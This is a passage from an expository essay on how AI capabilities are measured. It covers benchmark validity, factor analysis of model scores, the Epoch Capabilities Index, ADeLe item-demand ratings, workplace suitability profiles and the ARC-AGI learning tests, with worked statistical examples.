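The 78.2% figure makes the field look better than it is, because almost half of those definitions (47.8%) were of constructs whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. Also, 61.2% of the benchmarks treated their construct as a combination of several abilities, and a single score for such a construct may not show which ability is missing.

These percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that each had two expert readers, agreement between the readers was only 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

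Bean and colleagues call GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, though they would have liked it to include some secret items and an analysis of the models' errors. They are less comfortable when people extend the claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". The problems require reading, reasoning and arithmetic, and one percentage can't show how much each contributed to a failure.

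### Exams for people

In 38.2% of the benchmarks, at least some items came from human exams or other existing material. A medical exam covers only a small part of a doctor's work, and examiners rely on what is usually true of the people who pass it. A person who can answer a hard question about drug interactions can almost certainly also read a label and notice that two patients have the same surname, so the exam doesn't need to test those things.

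This reliance has some statistical support. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cite an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between people's scores on a wide range of cognitive tests, so people who do well on one tend to do well on others. But psychologists found those correlations in people, and a model learns differently. It may answer the question about drug interactions and still mix up the patients.

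Kearns raises the same problem with the International Mathematical Olympiad, where language models reached gold-medal standard in 2025. If a teenager did this, we would call the ability behind it mathematical reasoning and expect it to show up in other mathematical work. Whether we should expect the same of a model depends on how scores on different tests correlate across models.

Exam writers also leave out questions that any candidate would get right, and they rarely ask the same question twice in different words. This saves time when testing people, but when testing models it removes items that could have exposed a weakness.

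A human exam can still be useful for models, but testers have to establish its validity again with data from models. They could also use those data to answer Raji and colleagues, because testers don't need to sample every kind of task if success on a few kinds reliably predicts success on the rest.

### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests were all positively correlated. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explained these correlations. Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding how few underlying variables, or factors, could account for such a pattern.

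Suppose many models take tests of addition, history and programming, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. The analyst first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. Next, the analyst looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. To stop the sum from growing just because the weights do, the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Since the tests are all alike here, each gets a weight of 1/√3, and the variance of the sum is

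(3 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6.

The 3 is the sum of the tests' variances, and the 6 × 0.8 is the sum of the correlations between them, with each of the three pairs counted twice. This weighted sum is the first principal component. It accounts for 2.6/3, or about 87%, of the variance, so one number per model describes most of the differences between models on all three tests.

With *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Three tests that correlate at 0.5 give 67%, but 30 such tests give only 52%. A large share is therefore less impressive when there are few tests.

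The example uses principal component analysis, which describes the scores as they are. Factor analysis in the strict sense assumes that each score is the sum of a contribution from the common factor and a remainder specific to that test. In the example, the common factor would then account for 80% of the variance instead of 87%. Researchers use both methods on language models and often compare the results directly.

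Neither method shows why the tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as a single capacity that causes the scores. Psychologists have confirmed the regularity many times, but the idea of a single capacity is still disputed after more than a century. Tests might also correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, or because abilities help each other develop.

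### One factor, two or three?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling, which is hard to explain if models differ in only one ability. However, 29 is a very small sample for this method, many of the models were versions of one another, and the statistical fit was poor.

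Ilić and Gignac had far more data. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed closely related ones until 591 were left, and analyzed their scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% usually found in people. They had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, such as reasoning and mathematical knowledge, but found only one, for knowledge and reading.

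The choice of tests probably made the general factor stronger. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, so they share a multiple-choice format as well as any common ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the tests were less varied than those in a good human intelligence test, and they avoid calling the factor intelligence.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from 2025, used newer and harder benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variance in scores. Another, much smaller component barely exceeded what random data would produce. Models that scored high on this smaller component were good at tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness". The analysis filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made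 the data look tidier than they were.

In all three studies, models that did well on one test tended to do well on others, so the results conflict less than the different numbers of factors suggest. Burnell's three factors were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, so an analyst could put a general factor above them. Larger studies since then have also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions, and preferred a description with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark.

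The number of factors that appear also depends on technical choices. Kearns analysed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language problems. When the analysis used plain percentage scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When the same scores were first put through a standard transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, two factors of similar size appeared, accounting for 41% and 37%.

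### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension describes most of the differences between models, it is tempting to give each model a single number. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index does this with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ gets an item right is

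1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability. If *a* is 1, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit more ability raises this to 73%, and another unit to 88%.

The index treats a whole benchmark somewhat like an item, with its own difficulty and steepness, and uses the curve to describe the expected score. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose a model from 2023 took an easy benchmark and a model from 2026 took a hard one. If models from the years between took both, their scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the 2023 and 2026 models can be placed on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Epoch AI's collaborators, describes the method.

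Epoch AI's index has no natural unit and no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Specialised models can score low on the index even if they are very good in their own field.

General capability is also hard to measure in equal steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where nobody can show that going from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The statistical model's assumptions determine the size of the intervals. The index can support the claim that one model is ahead of another, but a steeper graph is weaker evidence that progress has sped up.

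### Does the general factor depend on who takes the tests?

The ADeLe Team, who prefer to rate in advance what each item demands, argue that factor analysis needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests. Human abilities have a fairly stable structure, but developers replace the population of models every few months. Factor analysis also can't find an ability that every model has or every model lacks, because it produces no differences in scores. If all the models in a study lost track of long chains of carries, the analysis would not reveal the problem.

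Mixing old and new models can also create a general factor. Imagine two generations of models, equally numerous, that take tests of addition, history and programming. Within each generation, scores on the three tests are completely unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points. But the newer models score 40 points higher on everything. When an analyst puts both generations together, the difference between them adds 400 to each test's variance of 100, and the correlation between any two tests is

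400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8.

The first component again accounts for 87% of the variance, even though a buyer who knew a model's generation would learn nothing about its skill at history from its skill at addition. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in benchmarks that cover long periods, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Model size has a similar effect. In Kearns's data, correcting for the number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the correlation but not most of it.

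Krakauer found that the first component of scores on four benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. This is weak evidence that models have begun to specialise, because the later group contained only four models, and even unrelated scores from four models would often give a first component with more than half the variance. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm the change.

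Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Under the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's investment in programming agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

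The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has prepared for. A high index would suggest that a system can do well on them in the deep world, but would mean little in the contingent world. François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, has long argued that enough training data can produce skill without general reasoning. Testing this with the index would require an unusual benchmark, one whose contents were absent from training, and outsiders don't know what the training contained.

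### What a general score can still predict

Defenders of these measures can accept most of the objection, because a summary can be useful without describing a single cause, and its users can recalculate it when the models change.

The figures from Ilić and Gignac give an idea of how useful it is. Scores on their tests had an average standard deviation of about 20 points. A factor that explains 65.6% of the variance leaves 34.4% unexplained, so someone who knew a model's general factor exactly would typically miss its score on a test by

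20 × √0.344 ≈ 12 points.

That is a real improvement on guessing the average, but it isn't good enough to replace a test of the skill someone needs.

Forecasts for new tasks have done reasonably well too. Kearns hid one of the 19 tasks at a time, used the weaker models to work out how it related to the others, and predicted how the strongest fifth of models would do on it. Predictions from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Principal components reduced this to 1.47 and Kearns's own factors to 1.16, though the difference between those two could be due to chance. The hidden tasks came from the same collection as the rest, so they were only partly new.

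A general score is less reliable for picking the very best model. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models on their leaderboard by the general factor, after correcting for differences between contributors and types of training. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Either ranking can therefore be used to find a good model, but the top model differs between them.

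### What individual questions measure

A benchmark's name may be a poor guide to what its questions have in common. Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks and found that some of their statistical models still fitted well.

*BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, examines benchmarks question by question. It uses multidimensional item response theory, in which a model has several abilities and each question can depend on more than one. The researchers applied it to results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. The data didn't label the benchmarks by type, but each time the researchers ran the analysis, it produced two main dimensions that matched this division.

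Most benchmarks matched their intended purpose, but BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. One of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong because it relies on a stereotype about age or because it confuses who did what. Burnell and colleagues had noticed the same thing in 2023 with a different method and much older models, so the finding is probably not an artifact of one analysis.

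WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. In Ai2's safety suite, a model scores well on it by refusing or failing to provide that knowledge, and models that were better at reasoning scored lower. Averaging WMDP with the other safety benchmarks would therefore partly penalize models for being capable.

Ai2 also found that the average score on a single benchmark can combine different things, though it doesn't conclude that such benchmarks are bad. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests, which test whether a model can be tricked, and harmless ones, which test whether it refuses too readily. Scores on the harmful requests correlated with safety, and scores on the harmless ones with reasoning. In HarmBench, scores on requests for a phishing email depended on safety, but scores on requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which test respect for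 copyright, depended on it much less.

The two dimensions depend on which benchmarks the researchers included. Ten of the 16 were about safety, so a safety dimension was likely to appear. Ilić and Gignac couldn't have found one because none of their tests was about safety. "General reasoning" is a label people gave to whatever the other six benchmarks share. If the researchers had added tests of vision or of long projects, they might have needed more dimensions.

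*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench from October, also rejects the idea that the benchmark's questions measure one thing. It compared the correlations between questions with those in random data that had the same pass rates, and found more structure than a single clean factor would leave. It limits this result to the models in its sample, which included 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. If later models all refused the phishing requests, those questions would no longer distinguish between models, and HarmBench scores would mostly reflect how models handle song lyrics.

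## Can success on new items be predicted from what each item demands?

An average over HarmBench combines phishing requests with requests for song lyrics, so it doesn't show how a model will handle either. A tester can avoid this problem by describing what each item requires, such as the number of columns that carry in the addition test. If a model gets nearly every sum with one carry right and most sums with four carries wrong, the tester can predict its success on a new sum by counting the carries.

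Researchers first did this by hand for small sets of tasks. In 2022 Burnell and colleagues drew "agent characteristic grids" for Animal-AI, a competition in which programs look for food in a virtual arena. The grids show how a program's success varies with features of the task, such as the food's size and distance. Two programs with the same average success can have very different grids. In 2023 Burden and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate a system's abilities from the demands of each item and whether the system succeeded on it. Both methods were hard to apply to thousands of items because experts had to decide which features mattered and describe each item in those terms.

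In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to describe test items. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), puts items and models on the same 18 scales, so a tester can compare what an item requires with what a model can do.

### How ADeLe rates items and models

A demand level is a rating of how much of an ability an item requires. In ADeLe, it runs from 0, when the item doesn't require the ability, to 5 or more. Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each scale that describes every level and gives three example items for each level.

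Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must predict where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The other two scales measure things that change an item's difficulty without changing the ability it requires. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item has appeared on the web or in textbooks, and volume is how long a competent person would need to complete it. An item with ten simple additions has more volume than an item with one, but requires the same level of quantitative reasoning. A 19th rating measures how likely a guess is to be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

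To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about a tenth as many people can reach each level as can reach the one below. About one person in a thousand would succeed at level 4. They based the rule on education statistics for the knowledge scales and extended it to the others, but they haven't calibrated the scales with a sample of people.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items for each scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

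The researchers gave all the items to 15 language models. For each model and each scale, they plotted the share of right answers at each demand level. Most items require several abilities, so at each level they kept only the items with no higher demand on any other scale. They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the results and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

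For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It will miss some items below that level and get some above it right. Its average score on the roughly 3,800 items behind this curve was 62%. If a tester added 500 copies of every level-5 item, the average would fall below 40%, but the share of right answers at each level and the model's ability would stay the same.

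### From abilities to a prediction

The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example with four abilities. A system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) meets an item with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). Three of its abilities exceed the item's demands, but the second is 2 and the item requires 4. Zhou and colleagues therefore predict failure and give the second ability as the reason. Raising that ability to 5, or lowering the second demand to 1, would make success likely, but raising the third ability would not fix the shortfall.

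How confident this prediction should be depends on how the abilities combine. In the supplement to the published paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues apply the curve from item response theory to each demand separately, with the demand as the difficulty and a steepness of 1. In the example, this gives the system chances of about 73%, 12%, 95% and 88% of meeting the four demands. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the system has a 12% chance of success. If strengths can fully make up for weaknesses, its chance is the ordinary average of the four, 67%. The researchers got their best results with a rule between the ordinary average and the geometric mean, which gives 57% here. The confident prediction of failure therefore assumes that nothing can compensate for the missing ability. That is reasonable if the item requires a fact the system doesn't know, but less so if the system could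 reason its way to the fact.

The profiles can explain why a model does well on one reasoning test and badly on another. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH (a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems), 59.1% on the science questions of GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. People have used all four to test reasoning, so someone could cite this model as proof either that language models can reason or that they can't. The model's abilities in quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and abstraction were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while the hard OlymMATH problems are mostly around 4. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH problems, but much more knowledge of science.

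The profile explains the order of these scores better than their size. An ability of 4.2 or more suggests that the model should meet a level-4 demand at least half the time, yet it solved only 13.3% of the hard problems. This may be because these problems make several demands near the model's limit at once. A model with an even chance of meeting each of three independent demands would meet all three only 12.5% of the time.

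### Did the benchmarks measure what they claimed to?

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check the 20 benchmarks against two conditions. A benchmark should require a good deal of the ability it claims to measure, at a wide range of levels (an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1), and little of anything else (an average below 2 on every other scale).

None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. Only five had a high enough average and a wide enough range on even one of the scales they claimed to measure. Success on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depended largely on whether a model could find the relevant details in a long patient record. Questions in TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, varied most in how much everyday knowledge they required.

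The cut-offs are strict and somewhat arbitrary. A set of problems all at level 4 would fail for lack of range, though it could be very useful for comparing strong models. It is also hard to write a mathematics problem that requires no reading. The result is still good evidence that a benchmark's name doesn't show what its items require, which agrees with what Ai2 found by a different method.

### How well do the ratings predict success?

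For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest learns from items the model has already answered, using each item's 19 ratings and whether the answer was right, and then estimates the model's chance of success on a new item. The forests don't use the ability profiles, so their accuracy only indirectly supports the explanations that the profiles provide.

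The researchers evaluated the predictor with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

On new items from familiar tasks, AUROC averaged 0.84, with more accurate models given more weight. It was 0.81 on whole tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. The figures are the same in the 2025 preprint and the published version. The predicted chances of success were also close to the actual success rates, differing by an average of one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unseen benchmarks.

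Microsoft's summary of the work reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The closest figure in the paper is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. On unseen tasks, the AUROC was 0.85.

Zhou and colleagues note that predicting from a model's overall average would give an AUROC of 0.5, because every item would get the same predicted chance of success. This baseline is easy to beat on familiar tasks. GPT-4o got 99% of one benchmark right and 27% of another, so predicting from its average on each benchmark could also do much better than 0.5.

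A stronger baseline was a Llama model trained to predict success directly from the question's text. It did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on unseen tasks and much further on unseen benchmarks. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the forest. The ratings probably carry over better because they leave out details of wording that happen to correlate with success in one benchmark but not in another.

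The supplement has further comparisons, which show how much of the predictive power comes from which ratings.

| What the predictor knows about an item | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o's answer to "how difficult is this, from 1 to 5?" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

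A single difficulty rating provides most of the predictive accuracy on unseen benchmarks. The other scales improve predictions modestly there, and more on both familiar and unseen tasks. The difficulty rating might be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to trust a model with a question, but it wouldn't show which abilities the model lacks.

ADeLe uses only the models' answers and a description of each item, with no information from inside the models, and it makes useful predictions about benchmarks left out of its training data. Input-output tests can therefore support claims beyond the test, provided that the tester describes the items well.

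However, the predictions describe what usually happens and can't rule out isolated failures. For instance, the hidden group of failing sums that all include 4,321 would get the same ratings as other four-digit sums, so the predictor would forecast correct answers. For the same reason, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the ratings can't predict when rewording a question will change a model's answer.

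### Can a language model be trusted to rate the items?

Average results for all 15 models tested hardly changed when the researchers replaced GPT-4o's ratings of the items with DeepSeek-V3's. They made this comparison because GPT-4o was also one of the models tested and was the easiest to predict, which could have meant that its ratings reflected how hard the items were for GPT-4o itself. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, GPT-4o was still the easiest to predict, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. The quality of the rater does matter, since a much smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, lowered the average AUROC to 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on unseen benchmarks.

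The ratings still contain mistakes. GPT-4o gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, where the human raters had agreed on 0. The human raters had helped write the paper and knew the scales well, so outsiders might agree with them less.

The items were also unusually clear and easy to grade. The researchers began with 21,996 and removed more than a quarter, mainly because GPT-4o flagged the question as unclear or its answer key as wrong, or because one language model marked an answer correct and another marked it wrong. This filtering was sensible for testing the method, but people's real requests are often unclear and have no single right answer.

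### Hard items and strong models

The 15 models included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and several versions of Llama 3. Much stronger models have since replaced these, and the items were all text, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Knowledge improved with model size. Reasoning models did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information, and also at understanding other minds, though only about 300 items tested this last ability.

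A more lasting problem is that ADeLe had few very hard items. Even at level 5 the best models often succeeded, and o1 got 84% of the whole collection right. When a model's curve has not fallen to 50% at the highest level tested, its estimated ability is an extrapolation. To draw the curves, the researchers assumed that success drops to zero at level 20, where no items exist, and gave this assumption half the weight in the fit. An estimated ability of 7 therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

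Zhou and colleagues also found that predictions were less reliable for reasoning models. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 on unseen benchmarks for these models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers attribute the drop to the lack of hard items and to benchmarks whose demands barely overlap.

For o1, the strongest model, the detailed ratings may have added little. In a version of the predictor trained on all 15 models together, the 19 ratings gave an AUROC of 0.67 for o1 on unseen benchmarks, the same as the single difficulty rating. A predictor trained for o1 alone on the six most useful ratings reached 0.74. The extra ratings may have made the larger predictor fit patterns found only in its training benchmarks. If so, using more varied items would improve predictions more than adding rating scales.

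### Choosing the scales in advance

Zhou and colleagues chose their scales beforehand, drawing on research into human, animal and artificial cognition. Unlike in factor analysis, adding a new model therefore doesn't change the measured abilities of the old ones, and testers can keep a scale on which all current models perform equally, in case later models differ.

The drawback is that the ratings can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to include. The measured abilities also depend more on the test than the paper suggests. According to the supplement, the curves are affected by which demands tend to occur together in the collection. If items that require a lot of logic also tend to require a lot of abstraction, a weakness in abstraction will lower the model's measured ability in logic.

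Zhou and colleagues want differences and ratios on their scales to be meaningful, so that level 6 would be twice as demanding as level 3. The rule of thumb about how many people can meet each level is a reasonable way to set the steps, but it doesn't prove that the differences and ratios are meaningful. As with Epoch AI's index, it is safer to rely on the order of the levels than on the distances between them.

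### Newer models and workplace tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to six newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano. They wrote rubrics for 18 capabilities that most jobs require, such as planning and several kinds of memory, and had both GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate about 19,500 items.

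The two raters disagreed so much about two of the capabilities that the researchers dropped them. Demands for many of the others nearly always rose and fell together, so the researchers merged the remaining 16 into eight. Existing test items may therefore be unable to distinguish some abilities that seem distinct in theory.

Prunty and colleagues estimated the abilities using Bayesian inference, building on earlier work by Burden and colleagues. The method starts with a broad range of plausible values for each ability. For any set of values, a formula gives the chance of success on every item, with the weakest relevant ability counting most. The computer then finds which values fit the model's successes and failures. The result is a range for each ability, which is wide when the items provide little evidence about it.

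The researchers tested the calculation by inventing 20 systems with known abilities, simulating their answers and estimating the abilities from those answers. Estimated and true values correlated at 0.84 on average. This shows that the calculation works if its assumptions are right, but the simulation used those same assumptions, so the result doesn't show that real models combine their abilities this way.

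All six models were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in reasoning about objects, such as keeping track of things that are out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out most in planning, with 4.25 on the researchers' logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for the next best model. The highest estimates, around 6 for factual knowledge, are again extrapolations, because no item in the collection required level 5 of any ability.

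Workplace tasks are harder to rate than test questions, because most jobs don't come as a list of items. Prunty and colleagues instead asked 410 workers to choose the five most important activities in their jobs and to divide 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most for each. Combining these weights with a model's profile gives a score for how well the model suits an activity. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the score to choose where to pilot AI first, but not as a replacement for the pilot. The score isn't a chance of success, because a capability can be very important to a job without the job requiring a high level of it. Simple arithmetic is essential to a cashier, for instance, and almost any model can do it well enough.

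The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, rely on experts to assess the abilities of AI rather than the demands of tasks. They describe nine areas of human ability, including language, social interaction and handling objects, on five-level scales, and experts judge which level current AI has reached. This lets the OECD cover areas such as robotics, where there are few good collections of test items. But a level describes the state of AI in general and can't be used to predict whether a particular model will get a particular item right. Experts also have to revise their judgements as new models appear. Prunty and colleagues argue that experts are poorly placed to predict how an unfamiliar AI system will perform but know well what their own work requires, which changes much more slowly.

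## Do tests of learning unfamiliar tasks escape the limits of skill tests?

Ability profiles describe what a system can already do. Some researchers would rather measure how efficiently it learns something new, since developers can't prepare a model for a task they have never seen. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that began in 2019. The leading models' scores on its newest games rose from near zero to near perfect in less than six months of 2026. Some of that rise came from the software around the models, and some may have come from practice on similar games.

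### How to buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce as much of it as they like by building in knowledge, as the makers of Deep Blue did for chess, or by adding training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a vast number of game situations with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would have learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere. Similarly, a table of all 100 million sums would get a perfect score on the addition test but have no entry for 10,000 + 1.

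Like exam results, skill at a task is better evidence of a general ability to learn in people than in machines. Someone who has learned chess can probably learn other difficult things, but a chess program may have got its skill in a way that helps with nothing else.

Chollet concludes that tests should measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is the average, across those tasks, of

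(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

The last three terms are all defined relative to the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program's information the system has before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising, as a fraction of the information in that program. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program's information that is still missing, given the system's initial knowledge and the simplest program that handles the practice cases perfectly.

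Suppose a system practises only on sums without carries. Unless the programming language has addition built in, the simplest program that gets these right adds each column separately. That program fails when the test includes carries, so generalization difficulty is above zero. If the practice had included carries, the simplest program would be ordinary addition, and generalization difficulty would be zero.

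Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill at the same task. The first needs 0.4 of experience, while the second needs the same lessons repeatedly, which brings its experience to 1.0. Adding priors and experience gives denominators of 0.6 and 1.2, so the first system's rating is twice as high. The table of sums gets a rating near zero despite its perfect score, because it contains the answers from the start and has nothing to generalize.

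Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that performs a given task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests and doesn't claim it is the only valid definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the idea, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

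### From puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and simple geometry. With this design, Chollet tried to keep the formula's priors equal and experience small.

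Competitors still raised their scores with built-in knowledge and extra data, the two ways of "buying" skill that Chollet had described. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30 in the first version. A team from Nvidia won that year's competition with 24%, after generating artificial puzzles for training and continuing to train a small model during the test.

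General-purpose language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until late 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. By November 2026, the best scores were 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched on 25 March 2026, consists of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. With no instructions, the player has to find out what each action does, guess the goal, and carry what they have learned into harder levels. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. Half of the private games form a "semi-private" set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models through the companies' servers, under agreements that the companies won't keep the data.

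The designers also checked that the games differed from each other, treating two as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This check is weak because it can pass games whose solutions are mostly the same. If solving each game takes 1,000 lines of code and the two solutions share 900 lines, a single program for both needs 1,100 lines. That is only 45% shorter than 2,000, so the games would count as distinct.

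### How the games measure learning

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a player needs, including the actions spent exploring. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle as the human baseline. A system's score for the level is then

(human actions / system's actions)².

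If the baseline is 10 actions and a model needs 100, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A model that beats the baseline can score somewhat more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game.

To save money, the technical report sets a limit of five times the human number of actions. If the human number for a level is 10, a model that would have needed 100 actions has to stop at 50 and gets 0% for the level instead of 1%.

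Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%. One that matches people on the first two levels but completes no others scores 20%. A model that learned the whole game slowly can therefore score about the same as one that learned only the easy part.

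Very low scores are less ambiguous. Any model that finished every level within the limit would get at least 4%, so a score of 0.5% means the model failed most levels. It could get that score by completing only the first level, at human speed, in one game out of 13.

The human score of 100% in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) could easily mislead. It means that some people can solve each game, because ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of the ten testers finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

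The score also omits much of what Chollet's formula includes. It counts experience within the game but not what the system knew beforehand, so it measures learning efficiency fairly only if the games are unfamiliar. It also ignores how much computation the system does between actions. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of a human tester at about $13 a game before bonuses.

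### From below 1% to nearly 100%

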